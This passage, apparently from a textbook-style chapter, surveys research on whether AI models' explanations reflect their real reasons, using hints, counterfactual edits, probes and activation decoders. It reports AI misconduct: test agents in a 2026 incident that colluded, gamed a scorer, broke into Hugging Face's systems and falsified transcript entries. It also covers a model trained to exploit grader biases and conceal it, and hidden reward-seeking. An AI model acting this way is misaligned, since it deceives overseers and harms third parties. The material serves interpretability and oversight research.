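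(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

The test is also crude. It detects a word's influence only when the answer changes, so it misses a word that made the model much more confident in the answer it would have given anyway. It also counts any mention of the word, whatever the explanation says about it. One of the paper's examples asks what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. Adding the odd word "tutorially" to one of the options leads the model to choose a different one, that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, one model explains that Remy would give directions "without worrying about making sure they are accurate", or about organising them in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation contradicts the model's answer, but the test counts it as faithful because it mentions the word.

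### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied this kind of test to chains of thought. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers, and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

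Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may differ for current ones. But if a model usually leaves out a hint that changed its answer, finding no suspicious reason in its chain of thought is weak evidence that it had none.

### Training models to mention what influenced them

Cheah and colleagues tried to improve models' explanations with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces more of the outputs that earn a reward. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and rewarded an explanation if it mentioned an influential change or omitted an uninfluential one. Some changes were random words, and others were remarks that favoured a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C."

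The table gives the correlation between influence and mention on test questions:

| Model and type of change | Before training | After training on the same type | After training on the other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.178 |
| Llama, remarks | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.057 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.208 |
| Qwen, remarks | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.069 |

Before training, three of the four scores were close to zero. Training on a type of change raised the score for that type considerably, but did almost nothing for the other. The one exception is Llama, which scored 0.178 on random words after training on remarks. (The paper's text describes this transfer as going from random words to remarks, but its table of results has it the other way round.)

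The training also carried over unevenly to new sets of questions. On question sets the models had not trained on, Qwen scored 0.691 for remarks and Llama scored 0.246, while both scored below 0.1 for random words. The models seem to have learned to report particular kinds of influence on particular kinds of question. A developer could train a model to report that a teacher's opinion swayed it, but could not prepare it in this way for an influence that nobody had thought of.

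The gains are also in doubt because the researchers worked out which changes were influential from each model's answers before training, and did not update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that the trained models' decisions may have drifted towards the old labels, which would raise the score without making the explanations more honest.

### Supplying what was missing

When a model rejects an option, it sometimes says what the option lacks, which gives a verifier something specific to change. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models questions with several candidate answers and a short profile of each. One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama said it rejected *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile did not mention the director's death.

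Rastogi added a sentence to the profile saying that the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, concerning a Chilean football season, the model kept its original choice. (The sentence about the director was false, but this did not matter, because the model had complained only that the profile lacked the information.)

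The pattern held less clearly across the whole experiment. The largest run used 387 questions with four options each. Among the questions where only one of the two sentences changed the choice, it was the missing fact 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant sentence (confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). These figures imply about 25 questions against 7, so in most of the 387, either both sentences changed the choice or neither did. The difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or when the original models had six options.

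If a model makes the same choice after its stated reason no longer applies, that does not prove the stated reason was false. A model might have rejected a film for both its missing date and its title, either of which could have been enough, so it might still reject the film once the date is supplied.

With six options, the irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile of the rejected option than to that of an option the model had not mentioned. Editing the rejected option's profile therefore had an effect regardless of what the new sentence said. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, a researcher might have attributed the whole change to the stated reason.

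In about 32 per cent of cases where a model gave a specific complaint as its reason, the profile did contain what the model said was missing. Errors of this kind are much easier to find, because a verifier only has to read the profile, not run the model again.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model edits a text in a way that it expects to change its own answer, and the researchers check whether the answer does change. Larger models do better at this, and each doubling in size is associated with an increase of 12 percentage points. This is encouraging for the biggest models, but an edit that would change an answer is not necessarily related to the reason for that answer. A model could correctly predict that adding "not" to a review would reverse its judgement without knowing which words led to that judgement.

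### Reasoning that an agent could do without

If a chain of thought determines what an agent does, then reversing a step in it should often change the result. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tested this with an agent based on GPT-4o. Khanzadeh replaced the agent's first reasoning step with one that contradicted it, let the agent continue, and had another language model judge whether the final answer had changed. The answer stayed the same for 92 per cent of general knowledge questions, 96 per cent of science questions and 20 per cent of mathematics questions.

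Khanzadeh concludes that reasoning about familiar facts is largely a performance. In the paper's own observations, however, the agent often noticed the contradiction after the false step and corrected it in the steps that followed, so this later reasoning may have mattered a great deal. The numbers are also uncertain, because the paper gives its sample size as 500 queries in one place and 30 traces in another.

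Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, ran a more careful experiment on an agent that must choose between acting and doing nothing. The agent, Qwen3 8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each moment whether to speak or stay silent. It can make this decision with or without a chain of thought.

| Qwen3 8B | Spoke when it should have been silent | Was silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
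| Without a chain of thought | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| With a chain of thought | 23.2% | 57.9% |

The chain of thought clearly changed what the model did, since without it the model almost always spoke. When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning short, many decisions changed, and when they used neutral filler text of the same length instead, even more changed. So much of the effect came from disturbing the format the model was used to. Decisions were closer to the original ones when the model kept the first half of its real reasoning than when it had filler, so the content also had some influence, which Mendi and Bent describe as modest but statistically reliable.

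Mendi and Bent also tried rewarding the model for correct decisions that depended on its reasoning. This did not make the decisions depend more on the content of the reasoning, and they suggest that the model could earn the reward by coming to depend on having some text there, whatever its content. The share of cases in which the model's stated reason for speaking matched the true need in the conversation rose from 37.8 to 47.4 per cent. This makes the stated reasons better descriptions of the conversation, but not necessarily of why the model spoke.

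A version of the model trained to decide immediately, without writing any reasoning, made the best decisions. It scored 0.620 out of 1, compared with 0.536 for the untrained model with its chain of thought. A developer who cares only about performance would therefore choose the trained version, which leaves a verifier no reasoning to read.

### Cars that contradict their own reasoning

When a model controls a car or a robot, people can compare its stated reasoning with the movement that follows. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studied driving models that look at a camera image, write a short chain of thought and plan a path. The researchers used an AI image generator to add a cyclist to the road in one image. One model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Another wrote that it would yield but planned to steer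 without braking.

They break the reasoning into a description of the scene, a justification and a choice of manoeuvre, and check five links:

- whether the description matches the image
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification
- whether the planned path carries out the manoeuvre
- whether the path also fits the justification

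They trained a second model, called Pinocchio, to judge these links, and rewarded a driving model for reasoning that passed. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4 per cent of its outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4 per cent for a model rewarded only for staying close to an expert driver's path. Its planned paths were about 4 per cent less accurate. However, Google's Gemini model both supplied the labels that Pinocchio learned from and judged the final results, so the driving model may partly have learned to satisfy Gemini. (Gemini's judgements agreed with those of most human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the link.)

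The researchers also tested the models on 66 scenes with added hazards. The model trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and responded to it for that reason in 7.6 per cent of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6 per cent (about three) for the best of the other models. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes.

A failed check is strong evidence that the stated reason did not determine the action. If a car plans to speed up after writing that it should slow down, something else determined its path. A passed check proves much less, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, because a model could work out its path directly from the image and separately write reasoning that happens to fit. Ruling this out requires changing the reasoning, for example from "keep to the lane" to "turn right", and seeing whether the planned path turns right.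 Foutter and colleagues consider this generally impractical as a training method, but a verifier could do it for a sample of scenes.

Another approach is to build the explanation into the machinery that produces the action. Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, describe a robot policy that estimates how well its task is going and predicts its movements up to the next milestone, such as closing its gripper on an object. Both feed into the part of the network that controls the robot. An operator can suspect a wrong goal if the predicted movements lead to the wrong object, or poor arm control if they lead to the right object but the robot misses it. Lou and colleagues call these interpretations hypotheses and say that establishing the cause still requires experiments that intervene on the system.

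### Whether a model can report on itself

A model might be unable to explain its answers faithfully because it has no access to how it reached them. For example, in 2025 Anthropic researchers traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate total, while another calculated the last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

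The model's explanation describes a correct way to add and mentions both numbers. Changing 59 to 58 would change the answer whether the model used that method or another, so a test that alters one factor at a time would find nothing wrong with the explanation. Researchers had to look inside the model to discover that it had used a different method.

In another experiment, Cheah and colleagues asked two models to predict whether a given change would alter their answers. Llama's predictions about random words were almost uncorrelated with the truth (−0.013). After training on records of their own behaviour, the best versions of both models reached correlations above 0.5, although the paper's text and tables give different exact figures. But when asked to explain their answers, these models still didn't mention the changes that had influenced them.

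A model that can correctly answer "Would you have chosen differently without the word 'secretly'?" may still not mention that word when asked "Why did you choose that?", so it is worth asking both questions. The model could also predict the effect of the word without observing itself if it had learned which kinds of words tend to change its answers, as an outsider with the same records could.

A different experiment at Anthropic in 2025 tested whether models have more direct access to their own internal activity. Researchers identified the pattern of activity in a model that corresponds to a concept, added this pattern while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials under the most favourable settings. It almost never reported a concept when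 the researchers had added none. The text of the conversation gave no clue to the added concept, so the correct reports must have drawn on the model's internal activity.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident. If the researchers had also added the matching concept to its earlier internal activity, it was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended on a kind of internal record, and was wrong because the researchers had altered that record. Access to internal states that works one time in five is far too unreliable for a verifier to depend on, but it means that a model's account of itself can be more than a guess based on the text.

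### Motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

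Some of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and many worked together to trick the program that scored their work. About 700 took part in the attack. According to the report, the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing the answers.

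This is a contrastive explanation, and the investigators had good evidence for it. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The agents wrote this material as they worked, so the investigators did not have to rely on accounts requested afterwards. The stated reasons also fitted what the agents did. The agents already had a way to produce the answers the scorer checked for, so they had little need to steal them. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, and they had been looking for ways around this check before the attack began.

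METR understands that OpenAI had not set up this check. Someone who knew how the scorer worked, but not what the agents believed about it, could easily have concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers. Their false belief explains the attack, and the investigators found that belief in the agents' reasoning and messages.

Asking why an individual agent joined the attack gives a different answer from asking what the attack was for. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they believed it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help the other agents. A verifier who knew only the attack's purpose would miss this inclination, which might matter more in other situations.

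The agents had found ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such falsified entries. The ones the investigators found were all small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. However, the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer that could read the whole transcript would have seen it. The investigators were not sure why the agents ignored this risk. Since the agents were apparently not writing their chains of thought to deceive the scorer, the chains of thought are somewhat more credible as evidence.

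The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

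Most importantly for the question of motive, the investigators had no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. They therefore could not run the experiment that would best test their explanation, which is to put new copies of the agents in a sealed replica of the situation and tell them truthfully that the scorer checked only the final answer. If the agents then lost interest in Hugging Face, that would support the explanation, but if they attacked anyway, they must have had some other reason. Without this experiment, the investigators had a coherent account that fitted the agents' words and actions, and "seemed primarily motivated" is about as strong a claim as they could have made.

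### Checking a report by intervention

Language models' explanations often don't accurately reflect why they acted as they did, but a verifier can still treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it, as with the robots at the crossing.

Return to the model that deleted a folder and said it was empty. A verifier makes several copies of the folder, changes one thing in each, and runs the model 20 times on every copy. Suppose she gets these results:

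| Change to the folder | Deletions in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| A file added | 4 |
| A different creation date | 17 |
| A different name | 6 |

Adding a file greatly reduced the number of deletions, while changing the date, a control, made almost no difference. The model's stated reason therefore did affect its choice. But changing the name also had a large effect, although the folder was still empty, so the name was a second reason that the model had not mentioned. The verifier found it only because she thought to test it, so checking a stated reason does not replace searching for unstated ones.

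She needs repeated runs because a language model can respond differently to the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that this is one reason existing tests of faithfulness do not suit models that explain themselves. According to the paper, such tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Running the model 20 times deals with the random variation but does not make this assumption true. Two models could produce identical tables for the folder through different internal processes, just as a model that adds by carrying the 1 would give the same totals as Claude.

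The choice of test also matters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so each test uses a substitute with its own assumptions, and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models. A claim that a model's explanations are faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the test used. Rastogi's irrelevant sentences and Mendi and Bent's filler text both revealed effects that would have looked like faithfulness in a simpler test.

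The table for the folder shows that this model's decision about this folder depended on whether it was empty. The four deletions in the second row are evidence that the model won't spare every folder that has a file in it. If the requirement is that the model never deletes a user's files, those deletions already show that it fails.

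## Reading beliefs and goals from a network instead of asking it

If a neural network drives the delivery robot, its map has no stairs flag for a verifier to look up. The network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it acts. A verifier can record every number, but she still has to work out whether the numbers amount to a belief that the corridor has stairs. Asking the network is not enough to establish this, because its answer may be false.

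### What would make it true that a network believes something

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people who study the insides of AI systems should look for propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a belief, desire, intention or similar attitude toward a proposition, such as "the north corridor has stairs". A network in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so researchers need to identify the proposition. They also need to identify the attitude, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have one as its goal.

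Philosophers have no complete theory of what gives a system its beliefs and desires, but Chalmers finds two conditions in most of their proposals. According to the information condition, a state represents something if it correlates with that thing in the relevant circumstances. According to the use condition, what a state represents depends on what it causes. For instance, a system desires an outcome, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. The information condition works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. The use condition works better for those, but it often leaves several interpretations open. Many theories now combine the two.

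Suppose a certain pattern of activations appears in the robot's network whenever a corridor has stairs. The pattern meets the information condition. If it also makes the robot choose another corridor, it meets the use condition too. A verifier who wants to use the pattern to explain the robot's route needs both conditions to hold, because a pattern that doesn't affect the choice of corridor can't explain it.

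### A log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term goal for this research. A second system would take the network's structure, weights and activations, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and list the network's attitudes as they change. In his example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain move will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. A more ambitious version would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. A verifier with such a log could look up why the program made its move.

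Nobody has built a system that logs a network's beliefs and goals, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. A complete log would be infinite, because anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so he would record only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most significant ones. Some object that machines have no minds and therefore no beliefs. Chalmers replies that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. Researchers can define belief-like and goal-like states in this weaker sense without settling whether machines have minds.

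Another objection is that the network's algorithm already predicts everything it will do. Chalmers grants that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, but replies that people may be unable to follow it, that it does not tell them why the system acted, and that it can miss what many actions have in common. The objection that the content of a belief depends partly on the outside world is harder for him to answer. On many theories, a system has beliefs about water only if it has some causal connection to water, so inspecting the network alone could not establish that it has them. He suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or settling for a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

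Language models also give different answers to the same question when someone rephrases it. Chalmers thinks that in such cases the model has no stable belief and makes different judgements at different times. This is a serious limit for a verifier, because a log entry that was correct on Monday may not describe the same network on Tuesday. He also concedes that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade its log.

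### How a probe works

The simplest way to look for a belief is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations:

1. Run the network on many situations and record its activations. In some situations the proposition is true, and in the others it is false.
2. Train the probe to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold.
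3. Test it on situations that played no part in its training.

Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to play the board game Othello. They used probes to determine from its activations whether, for example, there was a black tile on square e4. They then altered the activations so that the probe would indicate a white tile there, and the network's moves became more appropriate to a white tile. The first result meets the information condition, and the second meets the use condition.

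A probe covers only the proposition someone trained it for, and it is not obvious how to train one for goals. Its training labels record what was true, but a verifier often cares most about the network's false beliefs. If a network regularly mistakes ramps for stairs, a probe trained on correct labels may learn to identify the ramps correctly, which would hide the network's mistake from the verifier.

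### Comparing beliefs and preferences with actions

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated an agent's beliefs and preferences and checked whether its actions followed from them. The agent, OpenAI's open language model gpt-oss-20b, had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also had the model choose an action at each step without reasoning.

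They trained probes for the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The probes read activations from the last three tokens before the choice, and the researchers tested them on states that they had kept out of the training:

| What the probe had to find | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
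| The agent's exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| The agent's position to within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |

A random guess among the 39 squares the agent could stand on would be right 2.6 per cent of the time. Multiplying the three probes' probabilities gives an estimated belief, which assigns a probability to each of the 142 possible states.

For preferences, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent values from what it chooses. They gave each state s a value g(s) and assumed that the agent tends to choose actions that lead to more valuable states:

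probability of action a = exp(g(state after a)) / sum of exp(g(state after each action))

A program then adjusted the values to make the agent's recorded choices as probable as possible.

The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action minus the expected value of the action the agent took, both calculated from the agent's estimated belief. In a constructed example, the agent assigns a 75 per cent probability to being in square A and 25 per cent to being in square B. Moving up leads to a state worth 4 if the agent is in A and 0 if it is in B, while moving right leads to a state worth 1 if it is in A and 4 if it is in B.

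up: 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3

right: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75

If the agent moves right, the gap is 3 − 1.75 = 1.25. If it moves up, the gap is zero, even if it is really in B and up is the wrong direction. The measure therefore distinguishes acting against one's beliefs from having false beliefs.

The average loss of value was 0.467 without reasoning and 0.268 after it. Reasoning brought the agent's actions closer to what its estimated beliefs and preferences favoured, although the probes could locate the agent less precisely afterwards. Okcu and colleagues do not count how often an action failed to follow from those beliefs and preferences, so the average of 0.268 could come from a few large losses or many small ones.

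The estimated preferences are also poor predictors of the agent's choices. In new states, they predicted 29.2 per cent of choices before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, while a random guess among four moves would be right 25 per cent of the time. A gap may therefore mean that the agent acted against its preferences or that the researchers estimated them wrongly. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the two averages may not be on quite the same scale.

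Three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall are easier to interpret. When the researchers asked the model about the same grid, it correctly answered each time that the way was blocked. An observer might have thought the agent moved that way because it believed the square was free, but this would apparently have been wrong. However, the researchers asked separately from the decision, so the model may have worked out its answer only when they asked.

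Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points to find out which move it favoured. In a smaller sample, they asked it six questions at each point, about the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door. The favoured move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of those changes (2.1 per cent) did any of the six answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. So the agent rarely changed its mind because of a false belief about these things. It may have changed its mind about something else, such as which route was shorter.

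To establish that the agent moved left because it believed the key was there, a verifier would have to show that it had the belief, that its preferences made moving left the better choice given that belief, and that it would have moved differently without it. The probes are good evidence of belief for simple facts, such as having the key. The evidence about preferences is much weaker. The study does not test the last requirement directly, because none of its experiments changes one belief about the grid and leaves everything else alone.

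### Decoding activations into words

Researchers have to choose a probe's question in advance, while an activation-to-text decoder produces sentences. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations. An oracle is a further-trained copy of the model under study. Researchers insert the recorded activations into its input, where words would normally go, and add a question. During training they use questions whose answers they know, for example because they wrote the instructions the model was following when they recorded its activations.

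*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. The researchers ask the question with the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that oracles with further training can fail to detect particular concepts even when they are present, so a "no" from an oracle is weak evidence that a belief is absent.

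Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a decoder that needs no question. It consists of two further copies of the model:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for paragraphs that lead to a close reproduction, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

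The measure of success is

1 − (average squared error of the reproduction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

This is 0 if the paragraphs are no help and 1 if the reproduction is perfect. The finished decoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A paragraph can score well without being true, so the researchers also tested the decoder on cases where they knew the answer. On five such tests, its explanations became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one, accuracy rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers also investigated why an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The decoded text suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English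 but left the reply in the original language.

However, a decoder can pass many known-answer tests without reading any beliefs. Activations contain a lot of information about the text a model has just read, so a decoder may recover that text and work out the answer from it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a language model given only the input text matched or beat the decoders on one common group of tests. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) cites the same problem as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

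A better test uses something the model has learned that the text does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its grading program and to hide this. When the model put chocolate in a recipe, for instance, the decoded text sometimes described this as exploiting a known bias. An auditing program with access to the decoder could identify the hidden motive without seeing the training data.

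No such answer key exists for whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers tried changes that should raise or lower this belief, such as rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests. The decoder's reports generally moved in the expected direction, even when the model wrote almost nothing about being tested. This supports using the decoder to compare situations, but a verifier can't use the result to determine how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

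### Beliefs that are present but unused

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a decoder that produces single words, the Jacobian lens. It ranks words by how strongly an activation disposes the model to say them, now or later. For an activation h in layer ℓ, the scores are

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

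J_ℓ is a table that estimates how a small change in layer ℓ alters the final layer, averaged over a thousand texts. W is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for each word. The other two operations put the numbers on a standard scale. Averaging over many texts helps separate what the model is generally ready to output from what it happens to output in one text.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the lens detects "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether the model used this word, the researchers replaced the part of the activations corresponding to "spider" with the part corresponding to "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The model then answered 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the replacement produced the answer that fitted the new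 word in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The same method can show that a decoded word made no difference. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish with several different tasks. The lens found "Spanish" about equally often in all of them, and each time the researchers exchanged it for "French":

| Task | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
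|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage, which has a French sentence in it, switches language | Yes | Yes |

The "Spanish" representation that a verifier could decode from the activations was not what kept the model writing in Spanish, so she would be wrong to cite it as the belief that explained the output. The model clearly still used information about the language in some other form. A model can also use information that the lens doesn't detect. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed length, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers until someone asked how long the lines were.

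Intervening can also connect a decoded belief to a choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, after instructions containing a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the decoded text did. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in that text, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. This result supports the explanation "it chose an even number because it believed even numbers earned a reward" better than the decoded text alone does.

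A failed intervention is much weaker evidence that a model did not use a representation than a successful one is that it did. In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues could read from the activations how decided the agent was, but pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random push. They note that the activations might still have influenced the move, since other edits could have worked.

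### Claims that the decoder invents

Decoders also produce false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the decoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues named a specific source that was not in the text. Its claims about themes were right more often than its claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers found these patterns by comparing the claims with the text. They could not check claims about what the model was thinking this way, so the patterns may not hold for those claims.

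Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, so a good reproduction does not rule out a false description. If the verbalizer wrote "Paris" whenever the activation represented Rome, and the reconstructor had learned to map "Paris" to that activation, the reproduction would be perfect. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a decoder whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, although simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

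Intervention helps here if the verifier predicts a specific result. In the Paris example, she could change "Paris" to "Madrid" in the explanation and ask the model which country the city is in. If the pair of decoders uses words in their ordinary sense, the answer should change from France to Spain. If "Paris" stood for Rome, the original answer would already have been Italy, which would tell her something was wrong. She would miss this if she only checked whether the answer changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a specific prediction of this kind with a rhyme. After they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words, the model ended its couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

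Such a test supports only the one claim the verifier edited. The same explanation may contain ten other claims, and for many of them nobody can say how the model's behavior should differ if they are true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately, and distinguishes whether the claim is true of the activation from whether it describes how the model then uses the activation.

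Several groups are trying to make decoders fabricate less. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the training so that the decoder models all the activations an explanation could fit, which slowed the growth of false claims. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first recover the source text from an activation and then have a separate model answer questions about it. People can read the recovered text and see where an answer came from. This method shows what the model read, but a verifier who wants to know how the model interpreted the text needs further evidence.

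*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested decoders on tasks closer to a verifier's, such as finding out whether a model had been misled by a hint or had silently made something up. Its changes to the method improved the results and reduced false claims. Performance on every task rose early in training, but on some tasks it could fall again if training continued for long. A verifier therefore has to test the version of the decoder she will use, on cases where she knows the answer.
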